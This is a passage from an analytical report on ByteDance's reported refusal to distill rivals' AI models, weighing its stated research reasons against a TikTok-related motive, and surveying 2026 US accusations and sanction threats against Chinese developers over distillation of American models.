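The evidence of Zhang's own role is weaker. Pekingnology presents the 2023 rule as evidence that he has long opposed distillation, but according to its own summary the model team issued the rule, and none of the statements from 2023 mentions him. 高允毅 quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese technology company who says that ByteDance distilled at first, until Zhang reflected on it and decided to take the longer road. The executive gives no date and may not have worked at ByteDance. The remark is consistent with ByteDance's admission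 that it used GPT data, but it doesn't show that Zhang was behind the rule.

A ban on GPT output was more restrictive in 2023 than it would be now. OpenAI had the leading models, so barring their output ruled out most of what a company trying to catch up could gain from distillation. For a while, the rule may have come close to a general ban on distillation.

ByteDance said it needed its 2023 rule against using GPT output to comply with OpenAI's terms. That reason does not apply to open-weight models whose licences permit distillation, and it would no longer apply to OpenAI's models if the company changed its terms. Zhang's 2026 position covers both cases. According to Guixingren, Seed did not explicitly ban distilling open-weight models until summer 2026.

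The debates that began in 2025 also suggest the general question was still open. Pekingnology describes the researchers as asking for an exception, which implies they thought some rule already applied to them, but management still had to consider the question at least three more times. The refusal that Zhu explained in December, as 邓 and 张 report it, was a decision about how to do research, whereas the 2023 rule was about complying with a supplier's contract.

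In the dispute over motive, Guixingren cites the 2023 date as evidence that ByteDance was not reacting to pressure from Washington, and the rule does predate the American accusations of 2026. But ByteDance adopted the rule to satisfy an American company's terms, so it does not explain why Zhang later refused to distill models whose licences allowed it.

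## Why ByteDance refuses: the company's reasons and the TikTok explanation

People have offered two explanations for Zhang's refusal since the story broke. One is that ByteDance wants to avoid further trouble with the US government, which has fought the company for years over TikTok. The other, which ByteDance's executives have since given under their own names, is that Seed will become better at building models if it does not train on other companies' output. Both can be true, and much of the dispute is about how much TikTok mattered.

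### The TikTok explanation

The Information, as quoted by Pekingnology, reported that people close to the company gave ByteDance's "complicated history with the U.S. government" over TikTok as "one reason" for the decision. A Chinese summary, 鞭牛士's *张一鸣：字节不会依赖人工智能蒸馏技术* (2026), likewise said that the history had partly influenced Zhang.

Other outlets made the claim stronger. Shopifreaks attributed the TikTok explanation to two employees who were at the meeting, and in its headline presented keeping Washington away from the app as the policy's purpose. Hess (2026), in *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*, also put the motive in the headline. But the "people close to the company" may not be the two employees who attended. If they weren't at the meeting, they may only have been giving an opinion about Zhang's motive, not reporting what he said.

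The explanation is plausible because ByteDance has more to lose than its competitors. A start-up such as Moonshot has no overseas business on the scale of TikTok, so an American accusation of distillation would threaten less of its income. 胡说成理 writes that TikTok is extremely important to ByteDance and leaves it few options. Avoiding American models' output could also protect the company from a trade blacklist or sanctions, according to 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026), a commentary otherwise hostile to Zhang's policy.

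Guixingren's sources disputed how much TikTok mattered. They told Luo Yihang that its future had counted for "almost zero" in the decision, and that the longer-term goal was for Seed to develop frontier intelligence on its own. Luo's article, *字节Seed为什么不蒸馏别的模型？* (2026), states in a subheading that Seed can reach the limit of what models can do only if it takes no shortcuts. 高允毅 describes the aim more competitively, as getting Seed's models into the world's top tier in the next round.

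Neither side has produced a document or a named witness to show what Zhang was thinking. Guixingren's sources knew the internal debates in detail, so they are credible about the arguments that researchers and managers exchanged. They are less useful as evidence of Zhang's private worries, since he could have thought about TikTok without telling them.

### Liang's denial

Liang Rubo, the chief executive, responded to the TikTok explanation at the companywide meeting on 6 August, a day after The Information published it. According to the quotation in 胡说成理, he said he had seen an outside report that ByteDance was developing its own models because of external pressure, and called this a blind guess. Liang said the real reason was that management wanted the team to delay gratification and lay a sound technical foundation. He considered this crucial for achieving artificial general intelligence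 (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

Along with the denial, Liang admitted to staff that ByteDance's language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones, though he said Doubao was still competitive and the video model Seedance was at the technological frontier, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026). 字母榜's *字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (2026) quotes his instruction to get the basics right on the language models.

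The Information had reported that TikTok was one reason ByteDance refused to distill rival models. Liang denied a slightly different claim, that outside pressure was why the company insisted on in-house development. His denial could be true even if TikTok was one reason for refusing distillation, though he gave no sign that he meant to leave that possibility open.

### Zhu's two reasons

Liang did not explain how distillation would damage a technical foundation. The Paper had reported that Zhang thought it interfered with long-term breakthroughs, but it did not say how either. Zhu Wenjia gave an explanation on 3 December 2026, in a speech at the award ceremony for ByteDance's scholarships. 王耐's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026) reproduces much of the speech.

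Zhu first conceded the main point of the researchers who had wanted to distill, that distillation was the easiest way to build a strong model quickly, and then gave two reasons for deciding against it.

The first was that distillation will become less useful. Zhu expects future reasoning traces to be harder to read and sometimes odd, because models will do more of their thinking in latent space, the lists of numbers a network computes internally. Writing a token loses information because the network has to reduce such a list to one item from its vocabulary. A model that passed the numbers straight to its next step would lose less information, but it would leave little text for a competitor to collect.

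Seed is working on this kind of model itself. In 2025 it released Ouro, a family of four small models that run the same layers repeatedly to do more internal computation. Later that year it developed Recycler, an architecture that reuses a model's internal numbers so that less information is lost when the model reasons in words. According to 邓 and 张, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses an architecture similar to Ouro's. Zhu's forecast therefore has some technical basis.

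On its own, the forecast is a weak reason to refuse distillation now. A team could use readable traces while they last and stop when they lose their value. A model whose reasoning was entirely hidden would still return answers and code that a student model could learn from. The forecast also applies less well to open-weight models, since anyone running one can record its internal numbers, although a student model with a different design could not easily use them.

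The second reason, which Zhu called more important, was that distillation hides the feedback a team needs to judge whether its own work is improving. After the quick gain from distilled data in post-training, developers can no longer easily tell how good the pre-training was or which part of the work caused the improvement. Zhu's argument was about what the team learns and did not rely on the common claim that a student can never surpass its teacher.

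### How distilled data can hide weak pre-training

Suppose Seed wants to compare two pre-training recipes, A and B, which mix the training data differently. It trains a base model with each, gives both the same post-training and tests them on 1,000 questions. Without distilled data, the expected scores are 50% for model A and 56% for model B. Chance affects which questions end up in a test, but with a difference of six percentage points, A would beat B less than 1% of the time, so the team can be fairly confident that recipe B is better.

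Now suppose the team adds a rival's answers to the post-training of both models. Say the rival's model scores 80%, and the new data closes a fraction $f$ of the distance between each student and that teacher. A student that would have scored $s$ now scores:

$$s' = s + f(80 - s)$$

The difference between the two students becomes:

$$s'_B - s'_A = (1-f)(s_B - s_A)$$

If $f$ is 0.8, model A rises to 74% and model B to 75.2%. Both are much better products, but the gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 1.2. On a 1,000-question test, the model with the worse pre-training would now score higher about 27% of the time. The team would need around 19,000 questions to be as confident as before.

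The mistake could become expensive later. ByteDance is pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 钛媒体. A team that picked recipe A because of a noisy comparison might use it for a run of that size. The distilled data might not make up for the recipe's weakness, especially on problems that the rival's answers did not cover.

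Attribution is even harder if the recipe and the data change at once. Suppose the last model used recipe A without distilled data and scored 50%, and the next uses recipe B with distilled data and scores 75%. The pre-training and post-training groups could each claim most of the 25 points. Only further training runs, each removing one change, would show how much each change contributed.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that distillation closes the same fraction of the gap for both student models. A better base model might learn more from the same distilled data. The difference would then shrink less, or even grow, and the feedback would remain. Zhu's argument depends on distilled data making up for poor pre-training rather than amplifying good pre-training.

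A disciplined team could also avoid much of the problem. It could post-train a second copy of each base model without the distilled data and compare those copies, which would take far less compute than repeating the pre-training. It could also measure how well each base model predicts unseen text before post-training, since distilled data added later cannot change that result. Seed already tracks something like this, as Zhu told the same audience that the pre-training loss of its internal models had fallen fairly quickly in 2026.

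A lower loss does not guarantee better reasoning or coding, so developers still want to test finished models. Control copies take computing power and researchers' time, and a team under pressure to release something has little reason to keep making them once the distilled version scores well. Distillation makes honest feedback take more work, and Seed's managers may reasonably doubt that their teams would keep doing that work.

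According to 邓 and 张's account of the speech, Zhu also argued that a team that does not know how a rival produced its data gets the result without the experience of reaching it. A finished reasoning trace does not show how the rival chose the problem, how many attempts failed or what rewards it used in reinforcement learning. In *张一鸣肯定是看过《天龙八部》* (2026), the columnist 六神磊磊 compares distillation to a cable car up a mountain, which is much faster than climbing but only goes to summits that other people have already reached.

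This reason matches what Seed's policy forbids and allows better than the forecast about latent space does. It applies to open-weight models, because publishing a model's parameters does not show how its developer produced them. It applies much less to self-distillation, because Seed knows how it trained its own teacher model and can repeat the training with one part changed.

### The price if the choice is wrong

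Zhu acknowledged that ByteDance was not fully confident of reaching a leading position, and that if it fell behind while developing everything itself, it might lose the initiative or suffer serious consequences. Even so, Zhu argued that AGI was still in its early stages and that a company that took shortcuts now would find it hard to approach the upper limit of intelligence.

Bloomberg reported in May that ByteDance's management was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, four times the 2025 figure, according to 邓 and 张. Zhu also said that ByteDance had not invested in any other company building general-purpose models, because it wanted to concentrate its resources. If Seed fails, ByteDance will therefore have no stake in a more successful Chinese developer to fall back on.

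An executive gains little by volunteering such an admission, so it is good evidence that management takes the loss of short-term results seriously. It is weaker evidence of motive, because the company would be accepting that loss whether it was protecting TikTok or its research.

### Whether the policy's date and scope rule out TikTok

Guixingren's argument from timing relies on the 2023 rule against GPT output. One reply is that ByteDance adopted that rule to satisfy OpenAI's terms.

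A second reply, inferred from the timing, is that even a policy older than the 2026 accusations could have come after ByteDance began to worry about Washington. The company's trouble over TikTok is older than the dispute over distillation. TikTok's chief executive testified before a hostile congressional committee in March 2023, a month before the date ByteDance gives for its GPT rule. The US law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's American business or face a ban took effect on 19 January 2025, the day before DeepSeek released R1 and set off Seed's first major debate. No source connects these events to the decisions on distillation.

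胡说成理 puts more weight on the policy's scope, and concludes that TikTok may have been one reason for the policy but was not the main one. It argues that if Zhang only wanted to avoid American scrutiny, he could have accepted the compromise of distilling only open-weight models such as K3. 胡说成理 considers that option free of risk to TikTok.

The claim that there was no risk is the weak point, because the White House had made an accusation against K3 itself. The German broadcaster DW reported in late July, in *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* (2026), that Washington was also warning of sanctions. Suspicion of K3 could extend to a model trained on it, though this is an inference. The same inference applies to other models, because Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the Chinese companies whose open-weight models Seed might have wanted as teachers were therefore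 under similar suspicion.

A complete ban would also be easier to defend in Washington than one with exceptions, though this is again an inference, not something ByteDance has said. The company could simply say that it does not train on rivals' models. If it distilled only certain open-weight models, it would have to show which ones it had used and where those models' abilities came from. The ban on distilling open-weight models is what one would expect if Zhang cared about Seed's research, but it could also be a cautious attempt to protect TikTok. It counts against the TikTok explanation only to the extent that Zhang thought open-weight models were politically safe.

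ByteDance may also have had a commercial reason to avoid distillation. According to Willison (2026), Moonshot's licence for K2, an earlier model, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users to display "Kimi K2" prominently if it used the model or a derivative work. 钛媒体 puts Doubao's monthly users at 345 million. If K3's licence had a similar requirement, and if a distilled model counted as a derivative work, ByteDance might have had to advertise a much smaller competitor inside its main AI product. Both assumptions are uncertain, and nobody has reported that licensing influenced Zhang.

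### How much the denials count

Liang's denial is weak evidence against the TikTok motive. 胡说成理 quotes it and tells readers to discount the official line as they see fit. The setting suggests reasons to discount it. Liang was speaking to employees who had just learned that their company would accept being behind. Telling them that the US government had effectively limited their research would have damaged morale and sounded bad to the Chinese public when it leaked.

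Suppose there was a 95% chance that Liang would deny the TikTok motive if it were false, and an 80% chance if it were true. Someone who started at 50% should then raise the probability that it was false to about 54%. The exact figure depends on these assumptions, but the denial is weak evidence because Liang had reason to make it either way.

Similar caution applies to the anonymous accounts. Luo's sources and Liang both said on the same day that TikTok hardly mattered, and two news outlets ran identical sentences about delayed gratification that day. The accounts may match because the explanation was true and widely known inside ByteDance, or because the company was correcting a story it disliked. The Information's sources may also have been giving their own theory. The best evidence would be the reasons Seed's other leaders gave at the July meeting before Zhang spoke, because the press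 had not yet offered any. Yang's summary mentions their explanation but leaves out its content.

The two motives are also compatible, and 六神磊磊 treats them that way. The column compares distillation to a technique in Jin Yong's martial arts novels that absorbs other fighters' strength but later harms the user. It names the compliance risk to TikTok, which Zhang did not mention, and a danger he probably disliked more, that Seed would lose the chance to explore and could only chase known targets. Zhang may have found the research argument sufficient and seen less exposure in Washington as a further advantage. In that case "one reason" would be accurate, and "almost zero" would fairly describe how seldom anyone needed to bring it up.

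In the reported remarks, Zhang, Liang and Zhu all defended the policy as serving ByteDance's long-term interest, not as a matter of fairness to the companies whose models others distill. Management could therefore revise the policy if it decides that distillation would serve that interest.

### Image-making and weak results

Some Chinese commentators distrust both explanations. 胡说成理 reports that the industry was sharply divided over Zhang's stance. One side called it a bid to give ByteDance a distinctive image in the AI race. The other thought that only a team that refused to distill could understand its models well enough to overtake anyone. 胡说成理 leans towards the second view and treats the ban as Zhang's first major technical judgement after nearly two years of studying AI. 鞭牛士, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that Zhang had stayed up late reading OpenAI's papers.

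Image-making alone would not require ByteDance to check its researchers' API use or repeatedly turn them down, and a public promise without enforcement would have taken less effort. An internal meeting was also an indirect way for Zhang to get publicity. ByteDance does seem to have been comfortable with the coverage once the story was out, though, and Zhu's speech in December was openly promotional in places.

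钛媒体 asks whether the refusal is an excuse for a company that cannot catch up. Employees told The Information that the reluctance to distill was seen as one reason ByteDance's language models trailed those of other Chinese laboratories. That explanation makes Seed look better, because it suggests that competitors are ahead partly thanks to borrowed work. But the order of events counts against it as the reason for the decision. According to Guixingren, Seed's weak results were the main argument for distilling, and management refused in spite of them. The weak results may instead explain why executives talked about the policy so much in August.

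钛媒体 also suggests that Anthropic left ByteDance out of its accusations because Seed's language models were too weak to worry about. This is possible, but Anthropic said it had found large numbers of accounts and proxy networks collecting Claude's answers, and such traffic can be detected whether or not the model trained on it is any good.

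## US accusations and sanction threats, and who was named

Between February and September 2026, American companies and officials accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. ByteDance was not one of them.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI, in a memo to a House committee | DeepSeek | No figure reported |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges |
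| 23 April | White House | Foreign entities "principally based in China" | Tens of thousands of accounts |
| 24 April | State Department | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | No figure reported |
| 10 June | Anthropic, in a letter to two senators | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, White House | Moonshot | No figure reported |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens |

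### The companies' accusations in February

In its memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work to train the next version of R1, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI based this on activity it had seen on its own platform, including accounts it linked to DeepSeek employees. It had been looking into the matter with Microsoft since shortly after R1 came out in January 2025.

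Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude models. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total, but its exchanges were still almost three times the number of examples that Stanford used to build Alpaca.

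Anthropic said it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It said it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched the metadata of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check these conclusions. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it argued in the same post that its findings strengthened the case for chip export controls, which it supports.

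Some of DeepSeek's alleged requests were for Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic counts this as distillation, but Seed's reported policy does not clearly cover it.

### The April memo and the letter about Alibaba

Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memo on 23 April describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* described those responsible as "China-backed", but the quoted part of the memo gives only their location. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

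The memo promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare called this underwhelming. Kratsios also warned that companies relying on distillation were building on "fragile foundations", because American developers would get better at detecting and stopping it. Zhu Wenjia had forecast in December that distillation would become less useful, but that forecast did not depend on such defences.

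In June Anthropic accused a much larger company, Alibaba, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total is about 1.7 times that of the three companies in February. Later in June, Alibaba said that it does not train its models on proprietary models' output, 胡说成理 reports.

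### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable, Anthropic's leading publicly available model, until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. Quartz (2026) reported that he accused the company of distilling Fable to build K3 and of acquiring restricted Nvidia Blackwell servers in Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to supply anyone on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

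Neither official opposed ordinary distillation. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation was vital to open innovation, but objected to large, covert operations aimed at proprietary technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* also reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought it too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

### Whether two weeks were enough

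Some American researchers doubted that Moonshot could have done what Kratsios described. Braden Hancock, of the Laude Institute, said Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, leaving Moonshot about two weeks to collect the data, train K3 and release it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his objection and said Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, also doubted that Moonshot could have moved so fast. According to 胡说成理, someone inside the White House told the press that the accusation made no sense at its core, but the article does not identify the person or the outlet.

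Freifeld reported that the US Commerce Department restricted Fable on 12 June and that Anthropic responded by disabling access worldwide. Some customers must therefore have had access before 12 June, and 1 July was probably when access returned rather than when it began. Moonshot could have collected some of Fable's answers at least 34 days before it released K3.

The time Moonshot needed also depends on how it used the answers. Two weeks, or even five, is far too short to pre-train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, so most of K3 must have existed before Moonshot could have used much of Fable's output. But a developer can add a rival's answers late in post-training. Collecting a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total, would take less than two days at the daily rate Anthropic alleged for Alibaba. If K3's pre-training covered 20 trillion tokens in 90 days, the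 same machines could process those 5 billion at the same speed in about half an hour.

These figures are invented. Testing would add time, and reinforcement learning would take much longer because the student model has to write its own attempts. Still, the figures show that Hancock's objection works well against the claim that Moonshot copied Fable to get K3, but less well against the claim that Fable's answers improved K3 shortly before release.

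A joint British and American government evaluation found K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at cybersecurity tasks, according to Axios. This could be because K3 was distilled from Fable, whose guardrails hold back much of its cybersecurity ability, or because the company built its own model and put little effort into cybersecurity. The finding therefore does little to settle whether K3 was distilled from Fable.

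### The September advisory

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. In its title, given in the NSA notice, they accused "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies" of "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns". The agencies alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They went further than earlier accusers by listing which models each company had allegedly distilled and for what purposes.

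SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) details the allegations, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds several dates. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models.

| Company | Alleged teachers | Alleged use |
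|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, from late 2024 | Training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | 18 American models, from mid-2025 | GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Customer service and multi-step tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning traces and reinforcement learning for M2 |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models, from late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and multi-step tasks in Step 4 |
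| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Reasoning |

The advisory describes Moonshot's use of Fable more narrowly than Kratsios had in July. According to Caixin Global, the agencies alleged that Moonshot used Fable's output for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning. Both are post-training methods, so Hancock's objection largely does not apply to this allegation.

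The case against DeepSeek also has a problem with dates, because most of the teacher models that SecureWorld lists for it, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released V3 and R1. They could have helped train later updates of V3 and R1, but not the original versions that made the company famous in January 2025. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list were available early enough.

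The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. If they meant what DeepSeek paid for access, the omission would be small. At $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of the published figure. The criticism is stronger if they meant what American companies spent developing the teacher models.

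News reports on the advisory describe specific allegations but mention no request logs, training data samples or tests of the finished models that would let outsiders confirm them. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than accusing Beijing of directing them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented even this as an inference.

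Their broadest claim was that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Records of requests could show that a company collected a rival's answers, and perhaps which abilities it was seeking, but not how much those answers improved its model. The Just Security article, written before the advisory, argued for sanctions but acknowledged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. As far as those reports show, the advisory gave no public evidence for its claim.

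The agencies also advised American companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning. A developer that distills a closed model may therefore be training on deliberately degraded answers. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers could get those answers too if a provider wrongly suspects them.

### Beijing's replies

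China's Commerce Ministry first responded after the accusation over K3. Its spokesperson said the Americans had ignored the extremely short interval between the Chinese and American models' releases, an objection close to Hancock's. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened to take all necessary measures to defend China's interests. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, published a translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, and remarked that the ministry rejected the accusation while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

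The ministry replied to the advisory on 9 September, a day after its release. It said the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" (translation by Sinocism, 2026) and called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. It accused American companies of imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions, and accused the US government of using its security agencies to protect those companies' interests. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. It did not answer the allegations company by company.

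The charge of double standards has some support. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open-weight models. But the two practices are not equivalent, because those models were published for others to use, while the American complaint is about closed models whose owners restrict the use of their output.

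Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They made no concrete commitments.

### What became of the threats

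As of mid-November 2026, there were no reports of sanctions, an Entity List designation or a new law penalising a Chinese company for distillation. On 16 November the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, but these do not single out companies for distillation.

Freifeld reported that an interagency committee had judged DeepSeek a national security risk, but that by June the US Commerce Department was holding off on blacklisting it to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. That month the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies over alleged military ties, a decision Alibaba is challenging. In July an administration official described talks about blacklisting Moonshot as preliminary, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Schwartz also reported a formal investigation,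 which concerned access to American chips.

Congress has been working on a penalty specifically for distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was introduced on 15 April, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add each company, and certain majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze a company's assets. The bill still needed the approval of the full House, the Senate and the president. In September, Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still considering such measures. Even if the bill had become law in early December, the first assessment would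 not have been due until June 2027.

Diplomacy probably explains part of the delay. President Trump planned to meet Xi Jinping in May, September and November, and new sanctions before any of those meetings would have been awkward. American companies also had reasons to object. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter on 24 July asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin Global. The Chinese ministry pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models.

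The law is another obstacle. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American developers had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A breach of a provider's terms would be easier to prove than theft, but it would not normally justify national sanctions.

### How much of China's progress came from distillation

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne reports no measurement from either side.

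Reuters found evidence that does not depend on American companies' records. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

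These documents show that Chinese developers used American models' output, sometimes openly. They are much weaker evidence about the strongest Chinese models, because most of the projects Reuters described were small or concerned one ability. The advisory's "billions of tokens" are few compared with the trillions a developer uses in pre-training, or with the few trillion distilled tokens in Zhu's example, though they would be plenty for post-training. The American official's claim could still be right if those tokens taught abilities that were otherwise very expensive to develop, but the known quantities aren't enough to tell whether it is.

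On the day of the advisory, Bessent drew a different conclusion, telling an audience in Dallas that Chinese developers distill American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to Associated Press (2026). Zhang's objection to distillation was similar.

### What ByteDance's absence shows

None of these accusations named ByteDance, which is consistent with what employees say about its policy. OpenAI and Anthropic looked for organised collection of their models' answers, and the agencies based their list on activity against four American developers' models. If Seed had collected millions of answers from Claude or GPT, one of these companies or agencies might well have noticed.

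But the lists of accused companies kept growing. Anthropic's February 2026 post named neither Alibaba nor StepFun, although the advisory dates their distillation of Claude to late 2025. If those dates are right, Anthropic may not have detected the distillation yet, or may have waited until it was more certain.

A clearer example in Reuters' review is a February 2026 paper in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to generate plans that helped train a smaller model. The advisory did not name Meituan. The agencies were targeting industrial-scale campaigns, and Meituan's project may have been too small.

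The accusations don't name ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu, all of which build large language models. 胡说成理 wrote incorrectly in August that only ByteDance was missing, and added that some media took this as strong evidence that TikTok explained Zhang's policy. A company's absence doesn't show that it refuses to distill. The agencies may have left companies out for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as an unfinished investigation or a wish to avoid another dispute over TikTok, though no report says they did so with ByteDance.

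The accusations also cover only part of Seed's rule. American companies can monitor only requests to their own closed models, so they could not have detected Seed distilling K3 on its own servers, as its researchers proposed in July. Most of the alleged activity took place before Zhang spoke to the team that month. ByteDance's absence from the accusations is therefore better evidence that Seed was not distilling American models on a large scale in 2025 and early 2026 than that its staff have followed his instruction since.

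## How ByteDance compares with other Chinese developers

Most of the Chinese companies that American officials accused have said little about whose outputs they train on. Alibaba and DeepSeek have each issued a denial, but neither denial covers as much as the rule Zhang set for Seed. DeepSeek and Moonshot also distill their own models and describe their methods in technical reports. Seed's rule would allow such distillation. ByteDance differs from them mainly in reportedly refusing to learn from rivals' openly released models, while keeping its own main language models closed.

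### What the accused companies have said

Alibaba has made the clearest statement. According to 胡说成理, it told the media in June 2026 that it does not train its models on the outputs of proprietary AI models and that it complies with intellectual property rules. Earlier that month, it had not immediately responded when Freifeld asked about Anthropic's letter to the Senate.

The meaning of Alibaba's June statement depends on the word "proprietary". In January, Alibaba Cloud's training data disclosure, *Qwen/Wan* (2026), listed synthetic data from "our proprietary professional models", such as maths problems from Qwen-Math and programming tasks from Qwen-Coder. Since Alibaba trains on its own models' outputs, in June it must have meant other companies' closed models. That leaves it free to train on the outputs of open-weight models such as DeepSeek's or Moonshot's, which Seed is not allowed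 to do.

Alibaba's statement also covered only its current practice. The April 2025 paper that Reuters found describes Alibaba researchers using GPT models to help train smaller Qwen models. The company may have changed its practice since then, or its statement may have referred only to its main models. The January disclosure does not make clear which explanation is right. It lists data from outside partners, labelling services and paid contractors, but does not specify whether those people may use a chatbot to do the work. In 2023, ByteDance was worried that its own annotators might do so.

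DeepSeek's only public denial, as of 17 August, came during the peer review of its paper on R1 in the journal *Nature*. According to 胡说成理, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned to reason by copying examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that text it had collected from the web might contain GPT-4 output. The two statements are compatible, because any developer that pre-trains on a large part of the web, presumably including ByteDance, takes in some chatbot text. But the denial covers only R1 and OpenAI, and the September advisory also covers Claude, Gemini and Grok, so most of the accusation against DeepSeek remains unanswered.

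Moonshot and MiniMax had not officially replied to the accusations by 17 August. The day before the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, Huang Zhenxin, its head of enterprise business, discussed how the company had built K3 and credited three of its own technologies, as Zhang Yushuo (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk’s Grok 4.5 Claim*. One is an optimiser, which adjusts a model's parameters during training. Huang said it lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. The others help the model with very long tasks and improve how information passes between its layers.

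Moonshot's technical work does not show where K3's training data came from, so it does not rebut the accusation of distillation. Moonshot could have designed a more efficient model and also trained it on Claude's answers. The technical work does make it less likely that distillation accounts for most of K3's ability.

| Company | Stated position on training on rivals' outputs | Main language models | In the September advisory |
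|---|---|---|---|
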